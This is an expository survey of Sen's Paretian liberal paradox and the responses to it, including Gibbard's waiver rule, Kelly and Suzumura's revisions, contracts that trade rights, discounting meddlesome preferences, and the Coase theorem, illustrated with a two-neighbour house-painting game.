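Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) believed that the conflict "persists under virtually every plausible concept of individual rights", but their paper was about how to define rights and did not examine the conflict itself. Later work supports this belief. Suzumura and Yoshihara report that Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997), in *Game Forms, Rights, and the Efficiency of Social Outcomes*, and an earlier paper by Pattanaik found several natural variants of Sen's impossibility for game-form rights.

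The painting game gives a fairly general result. We can assign the neighbours' preferences to the agents in any game form where two agents each have at least two options in their own domain and every combination of options gives a different outcome. Each agent then cares only about taking its one favourite option in its own domain and, more strongly, about whether the other agent takes one particular option that is not the other's favourite.

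As in the painting game, each agent's favourite is then a dominant strategy, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose their favourites. Yet both would be better off if each took the option the other wants. So when agents have full separate control in this sense, no game form can guarantee even one efficient equilibrium for every combination of preferences.

Perhaps people could avoid the conflict if they chose their rights themselves. Suzumura tests that idea with two people who must choose between two systems together. Under the first, each chooses a religion and whether to read a certain book. Under the second, society chooses a common religion, and each person decides only about the book. One person cares only about outcomes, while the other thinks freedom of religion is more important than any outcome.

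Both prefer the system with religious freedom. The first person prefers it because he would like to be a Buddhist and have the other be a Christian, which is what their free choices produce. But their preferences about the book are much like Prude's and Lewd's, and they end up with the wrong person reading it. So the outcome is inefficient even though both prefer this system of rights to the alternative.

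This result depends on which systems of rights the two people could choose from. Both systems leave each person in control of their own reading, so neither could have solved the problem with the book. The example shows that people can agree on a system of rights that produces inefficient results, but it does not show whether these two would have accepted a system that restricted their reading.

The right beliefs could sometimes lead people to an efficient outcome. According to Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Levi analysed how this might happen under certain kinds of behaviour based on beliefs. The painting game gives a sense of how special the beliefs must be. Suppose Alice thinks Bob will paint yellow with probability $p$ if she paints red and with probability $q$ if she paints blue. She expects to score $2p$ with red and $1 + 2q$ with blue, so red looks better to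 her only if

$$p - q > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

She has to believe that Bob is much more likely to paint yellow if she paints red, not just that he is likely to paint yellow. This is a strange belief, because her neighbour does better with green whichever colour she chooses and cannot see her house before he decides.

Sen and Williams also question whether the inefficiency matters so much. A man may care more about stopping a woman from reading a book than about avoiding it himself. But his wish about her reading need not carry more moral weight, because he has a right over his own reading and none over hers. If rights are valuable in themselves, or affect how much a desire should count, they may have to take priority over Pareto efficiency. Sen (1996), in *Rights*, adds that the paradox can affect how we interpret "preference" and "unanimity". These arguments defend the neighbours' rights, but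 the neighbours still end up with the inefficient outcome of blue and green.

### Game forms with an efficient equilibrium

Some game forms do guarantee an efficient equilibrium. Van Hees (1999), in *Liberalism, efficiency, and stability*, finds that at least one Nash equilibrium has a Pareto-efficient outcome if the assignment of rights gives individuals maximal freedom, or if everyone has a right to be completely passive and the social decision mechanism satisfies a further, mild condition.

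These results are compatible with the argument from the painting game. Alice and Bob's game has only one equilibrium, and it is inefficient, so their arrangement cannot satisfy either set of conditions. In particular, "maximal freedom" in van Hees's sense must involve more than each person's complete control of their own house.

Van Hees (2000), in *Negative Freedom and the Liberal Paradoxes*, reaches another positive result by defining freedom differently. Negative freedom is usually understood as the absence of interference by other people. Van Hees defines it in game-theoretic terms and shows that some game forms give everyone a minimal amount of it and guarantee stable, efficient outcomes. This minimal amount may be far less than control over a whole domain.

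A simple rule shows what can be lost in exchange for such a guarantee. Alice and Bob each write down a colour for each house. The painters follow the lists if they match and otherwise leave both houses white, which is worth 0 to each neighbour. If both write "red and yellow", each scores 2 and neither gains by writing anything else. The same rule works for any other preferences over a finite list of colours, because some efficient outcome is at least as good for both neighbours as white houses, and if both write it down, neither has a reason to change.

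But Alice can no longer make her house blue without Bob's agreement, so the rule has replaced control with a mutual veto. The rule also has bad equilibria. If Alice insists on blue and yellow while Bob insists on red and green, the houses stay white. Each scores 0, and would still score 0 by accepting the other's list.

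## Does letting agents waive or trade their rights restore efficiency?

Agents may not have to give up control in advance to reach an efficient outcome. In 1974 Gibbard proposed that they keep every right over their own domains but decline to exercise one when doing so would backfire. He appealed to a libertarian tradition of free contract, in which a person's rights are his "to use or bargain away as he sees fit" (quoted in Suzumura).

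### Gibbard's waiver rule

Suppose outcomes x and y differ only in agent i's domain, and i prefers x. If i's right were absolute, it would rule out y. Under Gibbard's rule, i considers what could happen after x replaces y. Other agents might use their own rights, or everyone might prefer a further change. If such changes could lead to an outcome that i likes no better than y, i waives the right to replace y with x.

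In symbols, $y \succeq_i z$ means that agent i likes y at least as much as z. The agent waives its right if there is a chain of available outcomes

$$x = z_0,\ z_1,\ \dots,\ z_k = z \quad \text{with} \quad y \succeq_i z \ \text{ and } \ z \neq y,$$

where each step from $z_m$ to $z_{m+1}$ satisfies at least one of these conditions:

- everyone strictly prefers $z_{m+1}$ to $z_m$;
- the two outcomes differ only in the domain of some other agent j, who strictly prefers $z_{m+1}$.

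A chain that ends back at y doesn't count. Suzumura explains that an agent who returns to y still has its right there, whereas an agent who ends up elsewhere may be stuck there.

For Alice and Bob, the rule works as follows.

| Right | What could follow | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Alice replaces (red, yellow) by (blue, yellow) | Bob repaints green, and Alice scores 1 instead of 2 | Alice waives |
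| Bob replaces (red, yellow) by (red, green) | Alice repaints blue, and Bob scores 1 instead of 2 | Bob waives |
| Alice replaces (red, green) by (blue, green) | Nothing as bad, because (red, green) is her worst outcome | Alice uses her right |
| Bob replaces (blue, yellow) by (blue, green) | Nothing as bad, because (blue, yellow) is his worst outcome | Bob uses his right |

The two rights that the neighbours use rule out (red, green) and (blue, yellow), and the Pareto principle rules out (blue, green). Only (red, yellow) remains, so each neighbour scores 2.

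The condition $z \neq y$ matters here. Once Alice has replaced (red, green) by (blue, green), both neighbours would prefer to move to (red, yellow). Bob could then repaint green, which would bring her back to (red, green). Without the condition, this return would lead Alice to waive her right to the first change too, and the rule could select her worst outcome.

In the book example, only Prude waives his right. If he refused the book, Lewd could read it, and Prude would rather read it himself. Lewd faces no such risk. If he insisted on reading the book rather than leaving it unread, the next change would be to his favourite outcome, in which Prude reads it. The rule therefore gives the book to Prude.

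### Why the rule always leaves something to choose

Gibbard proved that a collective choice rule can respect the Pareto principle and every right the agents do not waive, however they rank the outcomes. His theorem covers every pair of outcomes that differ only in one agent's domain, so it also removes the clash between the conformist and the non-conformist.

To see why, suppose every available outcome lost to another. Since there are finitely many outcomes, some of them would form a loop in which each loses to the next.

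1. Suppose an agent uses its rights at two or more points in the loop. Since it waives neither right, it must prefer the outcome where it next acts to the one where it last acted. Going around the loop, these outcomes would keep getting better for the agent until it returned to the first, which is impossible. Each agent therefore acts at most once.
2. An agent that acts once must prefer every other outcome in the loop to the one it replaces. The step leading to that outcome can't be one that everyone prefers, because this agent opposes it. Another agent must have taken that step by using a right, and the same reasoning applies to that agent. So if any step uses a right, all of them do.
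3. In a loop made only of rights, each agent who acts changes its own domain once and never changes it back. The loop can't return to its start.
4. A loop made only of unanimous preferences would contradict the transitivity of each agent's ranking.

No loop is possible, so some outcome always survives.

### Objections to the rule

Suzumura finds the result "rather hard to swallow" in Gibbard's bedroom-wall example, because each man gets a colour he unconditionally dislikes. His own solution restricts the Pareto principle and lets each man have the colour he likes. For Alice and Bob, the outcome would be blue and green, which respects their rights but is inefficient. Suzumura acknowledges the tradition of free contract but finds his solution more reasonable in this case.

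His objection has some force because Gibbard's rule does not require Alice's agreement. It uses the neighbours' rankings to work out that she would be wise not to use her right. The calculation also assumes that Bob can respond to what she does, which is impossible if both neighbours paint at the same time and cannot repaint. In that case, blue still gives Alice one point more than red.

Another problem is that the rule can choose an outcome from a large set but reject it once some of the other options are removed. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, proved that the rule thereby violates a standard condition of collective rationality.

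The neighbours' game shows how this can fail. Suppose the town bans (blue, green), which the rule would not have selected anyway. If Alice now replaces (red, yellow) with (blue, yellow), Bob can't respond by painting green, so she no longer waives her right. Bob stops waiving his for the same reason. Their rights now rule out (red, yellow) and leave (blue, yellow) and (red, green).

In Karni's view, this makes what is just depend on which options are available. But that dependence is hard to avoid in a theory where people hold back because they fear a response, since they lose that reason when the response is no longer possible.

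Karni also shows that people can gain by lying about their preferences. In his version of Gibbard's marriage story, Angelina wants to marry Edwin but would rather stay single than marry the judge. Edwin prefers to stay single, but would marry her to keep her from marrying the judge. If both tell the truth, Edwin uses his right to stay single, because he has no reason to fear that she will marry the judge. If she pretends to prefer the judge to staying single, Edwin waives his right and marries her.

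Edwin can lie in turn by claiming that he would rather see Angelina marry the judge than marry her himself. He then has no reason to waive his right, and if neither backs down, Angelina marries the judge, which is the outcome both like least. Karni concludes that the result depends on their personalities, what they know and the rules of their negotiation, so whether it is just depends on how one judges outcomes based on threats and cheating.

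### Kelly's revisions and the return of the impossibility

Gibbard's agents waive a right even if using it would leave them exactly as well off as before. The economist Jerry Kelly thought this too cautious, since such an agent loses nothing. In *Rights exercising and a Pareto-consistent libertarian claim* (1976), he proposed that an agent waive a right only if the chain could end at an outcome that it likes strictly less than y. In a further revision, the agent waives the right only if others could also undo every attempt it could make to repair the damage.

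Kelly expected these revisions to leave Gibbard's theorems largely intact. In 1980 Suzumura proved that no collective choice rule satisfies either revision for every combination of rankings, even if the rule doesn't have to satisfy the Pareto principle.

His proof uses a conformist and a non-conformist, like Bob and Alice with their white and grey houses. Bob likes two white houses best and two grey ones next, and is indifferent between the two mismatches. Alice's first choice is a white house for herself and a grey one for Bob, her second is the reverse, and she is indifferent between the two matches.

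Suppose the houses are white and grey. Bob can use his right to make both white. Alice can answer by repainting grey, which gives (grey, white). Bob likes this exactly as much as the mismatch he started with. Gibbard's rule tells him to waive, but Kelly's tells him to go ahead because he has lost nothing. The same is true of the other three rights:

- Bob replaces (grey, white) by (grey, grey), and Alice can answer with the other mismatch.
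- Alice replaces (white, white) by (grey, white), and Bob can answer with the other match.
- Alice replaces (grey, grey) by (white, grey), and Bob can again answer with the other match.

Nobody waives a right under Kelly's revision, so each of the four outcomes loses to another and the rule cannot select any of them. Under Gibbard's original rule everyone waives their rights, and all four outcomes remain. This avoids the contradiction, but neither neighbour's right then rules out any outcome.

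Suzumura questioned whether the refinements that break the system of alienable rights were right. Deciding whether to use a right takes a lot of information, so it may be unwise to use one that brings no gain. This favours Gibbard's test over Kelly's.

But combining Gibbard's test with Kelly's repairs also brings back the impossibility. After Alice answers with (grey, white), Bob can repair the damage by painting his house grey too, which he prefers to the mismatch he started with. Alice can reply only by returning to that mismatch, and a return to the start does not count as a loss. Bob therefore uses his right, and similar reasoning applies to the other three cases.

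The result could be due to both agents in the example having conditional preferences, so Suzumura tried protecting only agents whose preferences about their own domain are all unconditional. With three or more people, this still conflicts with the Pareto principle, even in its weaker form. In his example, one person's use of a right could lead, through another person's right, to the first person's worst outcome. Everyone would then prefer to return to the starting point, so the first person risks nothing by using the right and does not waive it. As a result, every outcome is ruled out.

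A possibility result needs a further restriction on the people involved. Suzumura and Suga (1986), in *Gibbardian libertarian claims revisited*, found that the Gibbard–Kelly claims are compatible with the Pareto principle if at least one person is socially unconcerned or liberal.

None of these revisions changes the result for the original neighbours. Alice would do strictly worse if Bob responded with green, and Bob could undo any repair she made, so she waives under every version of the rule. The impossibility proofs concern a general rule that must work for all preferences, so they don't show that Alice and Bob can't reach a deal.

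### Giving up a right by choice

In a deal, agents choose to give up a right, rather than having a rule infer this from their rankings. Basu (1984) examined the question of rights over rights in *The right to give up rights*. Gekker says in *On the strategic inconsistency of the meta-rights approach* that Basu's theorem depends essentially on a Nash-type equilibrium. Gekker tests the theorem with agents who have conjectures about how others will respond, and also considers coalitions and cooperation.

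To see why the equilibrium matters, suppose each neighbour can give up control of their house by an irreversible declaration, and the house then takes the colour the other neighbour wants.

This choice has the same payoffs as the painting game, so keeping control is a dominant strategy and neither neighbour gives it up. Letting them give up control is therefore not enough to produce the efficient outcome.

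A contract solves this problem by making each declaration take effect only if both neighbours sign. Signing gives Alice 2 points if Bob signs and 1 if he doesn't, while refusing always gives her 1. She can't lose by signing, provided the contract binds them both. Bernholz had already suggested in 1974 that people in the position of Prude and Lewd could both gain by exchanging their rights.

Subramanian (2021) brings waiving into the formal theory by letting the choice rule use, as well as the usual rankings, a record of which feature each person chooses for their own domain and who waives their rights. A version of Sen's impossibility still appears in this framework, but Subramanian also finds another plausible meaning of Paretian liberalism that is consistent. In the contract between Alice and Bob, for example, the rule could let each neighbour's own choice stand unless both have waived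 their rights, in which case it would apply the Pareto principle.

### Swapping the rights themselves

Alice and Bob could also trade control of the houses instead of promising particular colours. In Harel and Nitzan's *The Libertarian resolution of the Paretian liberal paradox* (1987), people voluntarily exchange their rights to decide.

Suppose Alice takes control of the colour of Bob's house and Bob takes control of hers. Yellow on Bob's house is worth 2 points to Alice whatever he does, so she chooses yellow, and Bob likewise chooses red for hers. Before the swap, their dominant strategies led to the inefficient outcome, but now they lead to the efficient one. The neighbours don't have to promise particular colours, but each must be unable to take back control of their own house.

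With general stakes, the swap leads to the double switch, so it helps both neighbours in the same cases as a contract about colours.

Prude and Lewd can also trade rights in this way. Prude then decides whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does, and he chooses nobody. Lewd decides whether Prude reads it or nobody does, and he chooses to have Prude read it. Both also prefer that Prude read it rather than Lewd, so "Prude reads" is the only outcome left.

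The swap does not help the conformist and the non-conformist. If Bob controls Alice's house, he paints it to match his own, and if Alice controls Bob's, she paints it to differ from hers. The four steps still form a loop, but in the opposite direction. Alice and Bob also have no reason to trade, because any outcome that pleases one displeases the other.

In *On the impossibility of an envy-free Paretian liberal*, Gekker (1991) compares Harel and Nitzan's idea of a non-exchangeable system of rights with the theory of fairness. In that theory, a division is envy-free if nobody prefers someone else's share to their own. Alice and Bob's original rights fail a similar test because each would rather control the other's house than their own. Gekker proposes several definitions of a fair assignment of rights and obtains possibility and impossibility results.

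### When agents would refuse the deal

An efficient agreement doesn't help if one agent has no reason to accept it. The outcome (blue, yellow) is efficient, but Bob would reject it because he scores 0 there and 1 without an agreement.

Sometimes even the best available deal leaves one side no better off. Suppose that Bob values his own green house and Alice's red one equally, at 1 point each, while Alice's stakes are still 1 and 2. The double switch to red and yellow would then raise Alice's score from 1 to 2 and leave Bob's at 1, so blue and green is inefficient. But Bob gains nothing by signing, so he may well refuse, which would leave the neighbours with the inefficient outcome. If payments are possible, a small one from Alice would give him a reason to accept.

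Deals also become harder when each person's choice has a small effect on many others. Imagine a street where each resident gets 1 point from their own favourite colour and 0.1 points from every other house that is repainted. If k residents agree to repaint, each of them gains

$$0.1\,(k-1) - 1.$$

Each signer gains only if at least 12 residents sign. Two residents who made a deal on their own would each lose 0.9 points, even though each resident on a street of 100 would gain 8.9 points if they all repainted.

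A contract that helps the people who sign it can harm someone else. If a third neighbour, Carol, hates red houses, the contract between Alice and Bob makes her worse off. The original outcome may then have been efficient for the three of them, even though Alice and Bob both prefer the new one.

### What a contract does to Sen's theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob sign a contract under which she paints her house red and he paints his yellow. Alice still prefers (blue, yellow), which differs only in the colour of her house. If she is decisive over these two outcomes in Sen's sense, society must not choose (red, yellow) while (blue, yellow) is available. The contract produces that choice, so it violates her right as Sen defines it.

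Sen's condition applies to the four outcomes available before Alice signs the contract, as well as to those that remain afterwards. Signing and then painting is a way of choosing (red, yellow) from among the four. It is reasonable to say that signing makes (blue, yellow) unavailable, but this describes only what Alice can do after she has signed.

The contract doesn't refute Sen's theorem, because it changes one of the theorem's conditions. Sen's condition describes an inalienable right, since Alice's preference is decisive even if she would like to trade that power away. The contract makes the right alienable, so her preference is decisive unless she has given up that power. Sen's impossibility theorem and Gibbard's possibility theorem are both true, and they don't conflict because they use different conditions. Neither theorem settles whether the law should enforce such a contract.

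In the book example, only Prude's right has to be alienable, because Lewd never needs to waive his. In the painting game, both rights must be alienable. If Bob could not waive his right to a green house, that right would rule out (red, yellow) whatever Alice decided.

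## Should contracts about other people's private choices be enforced?

Sen wrote in 1992 that he saw no reason why people should not, in general, be free to exchange rights of this kind by mutual agreement. But he objected that the contract would be hard to enforce and that the parties might have good reasons not to sign it. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, traces these objections through Sen's writings from 1976 to 1992 and defends the contract against them.

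### Keeping the bargain

In the book case, Prude promises to read the book, and Lewd promises to give it to him and not read it himself. Once Lewd has handed over the only copy, Prude does better by leaving it unread, because he would rather nobody read it. Sen pointed out that Lewd may have no way to make sure Prude reads it. Nobody reading the book is Lewd's worst outcome, so if he expects Prude to leave it unread, he keeps it. Lewd can also cheat by buying a second copy and reading it at home.

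Whoever enforces this contract has to find out what two people read in private. The neighbours' contract is much easier to police, because anyone can see the colour of a house from the street. Suppose a breach comes to light with probability $p$ and costs the offender a fine worth $f$ points. Alice gains $a_A$ by painting blue, so she keeps the contract only if

$$p f > a_A.$$

If $a_A = 1$ and everyone can see a breach, any fine above 1 point is enough to deter it. If cheating with a book is also worth 1 point but is detected only one time in 20, the fine has to exceed 20 points unless more inspections raise the detection rate.

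The fine is backed by the threat of force. As a commenter on John Holbo's blog post *Lewd and Prude* (2009) points out, if Lewd reads the book and refuses to pay the penalty, the state puts him in prison. Another commenter replies that the story makes sense only as an agreement between friends, since no liberal state would enforce a contract about what people read. But then nothing stops either friend from cheating, unless they value the friendship more than what they would gain by cheating.

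Chang treats the difficulties of enforcement as a practical matter. They limit what a society can achieve, but not what it should aim for, and Sen conceded that a trade could be good for both parties even if such difficulties prevented it. That is right about an outcome in which Prude reads the book unobserved. But an outcome is a full description of what results, so it includes any inspector. If supervision takes $c$ points from each neighbour, each gets $2 - c$ under the enforced contract and 1 without it, so they gain only if $c < 1$. Prude and Lewd may well prefer Lewd reading in peace to Prude reading under supervision, in which case the enforced contract would fail the Pareto test.

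### Declining the deal

People can have a meddlesome preference without wanting to act on it. Lewd might enjoy the thought of Prude reading the book but still consider Prude's reading none of his business. Sen wrote that the "odd contract" need not come about if people attach "some importance to minding their own business". When the political theorist Brian Barry defended people's freedom to sign such contracts, Sen replied that the real issue was whether people would seek them.

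Chang's answer depends on the meaning of "prefer". If a person's preference is whatever they would choose, all things considered, then Lewd's refusal shows that he prefers to read the book himself. The two men are therefore not unanimous, and the Pareto principle does not recommend the trade. Sen instead wanted to say that both men might be happier with the trade even though one of them refuses it. Chang accepts that this is possible but doubts that it matters, because there is little moral reason to provide a benefit to someone who prefers to forgo it. He adds that preference and happiness can conflict even when only one person is involved, as when someone would enjoy a book but leaves it unread out of moral conviction.

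This is a good answer to anyone who regards Lewd's refusal as society's failure, but it is less convincing as advice to Lewd on whether to sign. Chang thinks Lewd can't refuse for Prude's sake, since Prude wants to give up the right. In his view, Lewd could object only because he wants to stay free to read. But Lewd might also refuse because he thinks wanting to shock Prude is a poor motive. People often decline to act on a motive they disapprove of, even when the other person consents.

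### Is a right that cannot be traded a smaller right?

Barry thought Sen had misdescribed liberalism. In his view, a protected sphere shields people from unwanted interference but does not stop them from trading what is in it. Russell Hardin, another political theorist, counted exchange and contract among the most important liberal rights and called Sen "transparently wrong" to find the outcome of the trade illiberal. If Alice may choose the colour of her house but may not promise anyone a particular colour, she controls less than if she may do both.

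In 1975 D. K. Osborne went further and argued that liberalism and the Pareto principle can never conflict, because no one needs the protection of a right when everyone agrees, and the Pareto principle does not apply when people disagree. Sen called this a plain logical error. In the book case, the rights and the shared preference never rank the same pair of outcomes in opposite ways, but together their rankings form a circle. Chang rescues part of Osborne's idea by changing rights so that the circle does not form: a right stops ranking a pair of outcomes once its holder wants to waive the right.

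Barry and Hardin are correct that an alienable right gives its holder an extra option, but that option can be a disadvantage when other people can demand that the holder use it. In *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, Basu (2007) recalls that American employers commonly made workers give up the right to join a union before hiring them, until federal law turned against these "yellow-dog contracts" in 1932. If workers had been unable to sign away the right, they might have kept it and still got the job. Neither Alice nor Bob puts such pressure on the other, and both gain from their contract.

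It also seems plausible that enforcing a freely made promise violates nobody's liberty, but a great deal depends on what counts as "freely". In one of Basu's examples, a landlord threatens to stop trading with a merchant if the merchant deals with a labourer who has turned down the landlord's offer. The labourer accepts the offer and ends up worse off than when he dealt only with the merchant. Basu thinks we could reasonably call this coercion, even though the landlord merely chose whom to trade with and the labourer had a choice. He doesn't conclude that courts should void every contract between rich and poor, because the rich would then refuse to deal with the poor at all.

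Even a promise made without pressure restricts the person later. Lewd may want to read tonight, and the court would punish him for it because of what he agreed to last week. Barry's position gives the earlier choice priority, which is easy to accept for a loan but hard for slavery. Basu reports that Mill tried to exclude voluntary slavery by objecting to very long contracts, on the ground that people can't judge their interests that far ahead. A promise about one book resembles the loan, while a lifelong promise to read only what a neighbour approves is closer to the very long contracts Mill objected to.

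### Contracts that seem harmless one at a time

Economists often hold that a government should not stop adults from making voluntary agreements that harm nobody else. Basu considers this a good default and thinks governments violate it too often. But he argues that a class of contracts can be harmful as a whole even if each contract in it is harmless, a possibility he credits to the philosopher Derek Parfit.

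His example is a job with an excellent salary in which the firm reserves the right to harass its workers sexually. Imagine infinitely many workers, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. General conditions are worth $h$ to everyone if only finitely many workers sign, and a lower amount $l$ if infinitely many do. Worker $i$ also gets $g_i(1)$ by signing or $g_i(0)$ by refusing, so

$$u_i = \begin{cases} h + g_i(x_i) & \text{if finitely many sign,} \\ l + g_i(x_i) & \text{if infinitely many sign,} \end{cases}$$

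where $x_i$ is 1 for a worker who signs and 0 for one who refuses.

One signature can't turn a finite number of signers into an infinite number, so no single contract affects anyone but the worker who signs it. Suppose the odd-numbered workers gain 1 point by signing, the even-numbered workers would lose by signing, and $h - l = 3$. Every odd-numbered worker signs, whatever they expect the others to do, and ends up 2 points worse off than under a ban. The even-numbered workers don't sign, but each ends up 3 points worse off than under a ban.

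Once a ban is in place, an exception for one odd-numbered worker would help her and hurt nobody. But granting every such exception would bring back the outcome everyone likes less than the ban. Basu therefore thinks a supporter of the Pareto principle can reasonably judge the rule as a whole and refuse the exceptions.

Basu also gives a finite version. Most people can't taste one extra grain of sugar in their coffee, but they can taste a thousand. Similarly, workers might be indifferent to each additional contract someone else signs but dislike the combined effect of many. Basu models this by letting people's indifference be intransitive, whereas Sen's theorem assumes complete and transitive rankings.

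A simpler description, which supports the same ban, is that each contract does a small amount of harm. Suppose each contract on a street of 301 residents gives its signer 1 point and takes 0.01 points from every other resident. If everyone signs, each resident ends up with $1 - 300 \times 0.01 = -2$ points. Nobody would notice losing a hundredth of a point, but the other residents lose 3 points in total from each contract, so it never met the condition of harming nobody else.

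Two neighbours with unusual tastes do not pose this kind of threat. The argument would matter if landlords routinely asked to choose what their tenants read, and tenants who refused had trouble finding a home. Anyone making the argument would still have to show that the contracts together make things worse for those who refuse. Basu leaves the question open for hazardous work and for union rights in export-processing zones.

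A single contract can also harm outsiders such as Carol, the neighbour who hates red houses. The wishes behind the contract concern the colour of someone else's walls too, so we can't count Bob's wish for a red house next door and ignore Carol's dislike of it on the grounds that hers is meddlesome. Chang says the same about a liberal bystander who disapproves of the deal between Prude and Lewd. If we count Carol's objection, the contract is no longer better for everyone. But this doesn't give her a veto, since Alice could have painted her own house red without asking Carol.

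### Discounting meddlesome preferences

Instead of enforcing these bargains, society could decline to count the preferences behind them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences about what other people should have. External preferences include racial contempt and moral disapproval, but also the wish that a friend do well. Dworkin wanted utilitarians to ignore all of them. He argued that counting them is a form of double counting, because how well a person fares would then depend on how much others respect or like them.

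H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring external preferences seems to undercount the people who hold them. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what Dworkin needed to prove. He still excludes external preferences in many cases, because otherwise a large enough majority's hatred of a small minority could alone justify persecuting it.

*Bendy Rulers*, in the London Review of Books, objects that if liberalism rules out preferences about other people, then liberalism conflicts with those preferences, not with the Pareto principle. The two diagnoses lead to much the same remedy, because a rule that ignores some preferences can't apply the Pareto principle where people's unanimity depends on them.

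Sen's 1976 theorem, by which one person's restraint is enough, shows how little discounting is needed. Suzumura reconstructs it as follows.

1. Let $R$ be a ranking of all the outcomes that agrees with every protected preference, as coherent rights always allow.
2. A liberal agent $j$ asks society to count only those of its preferences that also appear in $R$. If we write a ranking as a set of ordered pairs, its counted preferences are $R_j^* = R_j \cap R$.
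3. The other agents may ask society to count all their preferences, so $R_i^* = R_i$.
4. A conditional Pareto principle rejects an outcome only if the counted preferences of all the agents favour another available one.

If at least one agent is liberal, some collective choice rule respects all the rights and satisfies the conditional Pareto principle, however the agents rank the outcomes. Ignoring ties, the rule can select the top outcome in $R$, which no right excludes. The conditional Pareto principle doesn't exclude it either, because that would require the liberal to have a counted preference for another outcome over it, and the liberal's counted preferences all agree with $R$.

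The liberal keeps every preference about their own domain, so, as Suzumura remarks, they need not become a martyr to liberalism. They also don't have to know everyone's rights and wishes, since a well-informed umpire can work out which of the liberal's preferences to set aside. Suzumura proved a parallel theorem for Gibbard's rights over whole domains, which protect only unconditional preferences.

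In the painting game, a liberal Alice withdraws her preference for (red, yellow) over (blue, green), because $R$ ranks them the other way round. This removes the contradiction but leaves the neighbours with the inefficient outcome. Bob loses a point because of Alice's restraint, even if he is not a liberal himself.

The theorem can also leave an arbitrary choice about which agent to favor. The two meddlers rank the outcomes w, x, y, z and y, z, w, x, and thirteen rankings agree with both agents' rights. If $R$ is x, y, z, w, the rule selects x, which is agent 1's second choice and agent 2's worst outcome. If $R$ is z, w, x, y, it selects z, which is agent 2's second choice and agent 1's worst outcome. This happens whichever agent is the liberal. Both selected outcomes are inefficient, because both agents prefer w to x and y to z.

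Suzumura also tried limiting the rights and leaving the Pareto principle intact. An agent then loses its right to replace y by x if y is at least as good as x for the worst-off person. If everyone agrees that agent 2 is badly off whatever happens, agent 1 loses its right and the rule selects y, agent 2's favourite. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) rejected such comparisons as a satisfactory solution. He argued that a person's claim to decide a private matter rests on its being personal, not on whose preference is stronger. He wanted society to judge how much priority personal liberty should have over the satisfaction of desires, taking account of the trade-offs that people themselves endorse.

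### Chang against Kaplow and Shavell

A liberal in Suzumura's sense asks society to ignore some of their own preferences. Ignoring people's preferences is harder to defend when they haven't asked for it. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell claim that any standard of social welfare that depends on anything besides people's utilities will sometimes favour a policy that makes everyone worse off.

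Suppose a standard $W$ ranks x above y because people in y owe some of their satisfaction to malice, although everyone is equally well off in both. Now add a small benefit for everyone to y and call the result y′. If $W$ changes only slightly when benefits change slightly, then for a small enough benefit

$$W(x) > W(y'),$$

even though everyone prefers y′. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that believers in the Pareto principle should give no weight to fairness at all, including in cases where people's preferences conflict.

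Chang avoids this by giving the Pareto principle priority. Fairness, including the discounting of external preferences, then settles only the cases in which one person gains and another loses. If only the neighbours' personal preferences counted, (blue, green) would score 2 points, (blue, yellow) and (red, green) 1 each, and (red, yellow) 0. In Chang's theory, each person is entitled to the best outcome by this standard but may give it up for one that everyone prefers. The theory therefore ranks (red, yellow) above (blue, green) and supports the contract. If Bob cared more about having his own house green than about the colour of Alice's house, he would refuse the contract, and Alice's wish to see his house yellow would not count.

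Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that fairness should be irrelevant when a reform makes everyone better off, including one person who gains a penny, but suddenly matter if that person loses a penny instead. Chang replies that the two cases differ in kind, because the altered reform may sacrifice someone to satisfy other people's external preferences, while the original sacrifices nobody. This is a reasonable place to draw a line, but it means that one person's loss of a penny outweighs other people's gains, however large, if those gains consist entirely of discounted satisfactions.

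Chang's ranking of two outcomes can also depend on whether a third is available. Since (red, yellow) ranks above (blue, green), which ranks above (blue, yellow), transitivity requires (red, yellow) to rank above (blue, yellow). If the town bans (blue, green), the Pareto principle no longer ranks any of the remaining outcomes, and the standard that counts only personal preferences puts (blue, yellow) above (red, yellow). Karni objected to a similar dependence in Gibbard's waiver rule. Chang acknowledges that his theory violates conditions that social choice theorists sometimes impose, but he considers those conditions too restrictive because they exclude theories with alienable rights.

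His theory also avoids the argument about y′, because its ranking of x and y′ reverses as soon as everyone prefers y′ to x, however slightly. Kaplow and Shavell's conclusion therefore holds for standards that respond gradually to small benefits, but a standard whose rankings can change abruptly can give weight to fairness without ever making everyone worse off.

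## Do side payments lead agents to the efficient outcome?

Suppose courts enforce contracts between neighbours, including contracts about money. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain freely over an externality will reach an efficient outcome. His Chicago colleague George Stigler named this result the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook. Medema (2020) thinks nearly every economist could state the theorem, but calls stating it "rather problematic".

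Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, give a version with five assumptions:

- property rights are perfect;
- contracts are perfectly enforceable;
- transaction costs, such as the cost of negotiating, are zero;
- everyone's preferences are common knowledge;
- the parties are rational.

Under these assumptions, the initial assignment of rights affects how much each party ends up with but not whether the outcome is efficient. Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. Medema reports that some wanted the theorem to be the default for policy on externalities, while others thought it applied only in a "transactions costs-free fairyland".

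The neighbours' game fits the theorem well. If we read the scores as dollars, yellow paint costs Bob \$1 and is worth \$2 to Alice, so any payment between \$1 and \$2 leaves both better off. The same goes for red paint. If each pays the other \$1.50, the payments cancel and both end up with \$2 instead of \$1.

The colours would be the same if the rights were different. Suppose Bob needed Alice's permission to paint his house green. He would pay at most 1 dollar for it, and she would want at least 2, so his house would still be yellow. The only difference is that Alice would no longer have to pay him.

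This argument shows that there are payments both neighbours would accept. But the neighbours still have to offer those payments, and each might do better by offering something else.

### Promises before play

Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, let the players choose their own side payments. Everyone knows all the payoffs. The players simultaneously make binding, public promises of payments that depend on what the players do in the game, such as "I will pay you 2 if you contribute and I don't". They then play the game with the promised payments added to the original payoffs.

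Promises of this kind are common. An employer may match its workers' gifts to charity, and a large donor may match whatever a public radio station raises in the next hour. Such offers give other people a better reason to donate because each small donation brings in more money.

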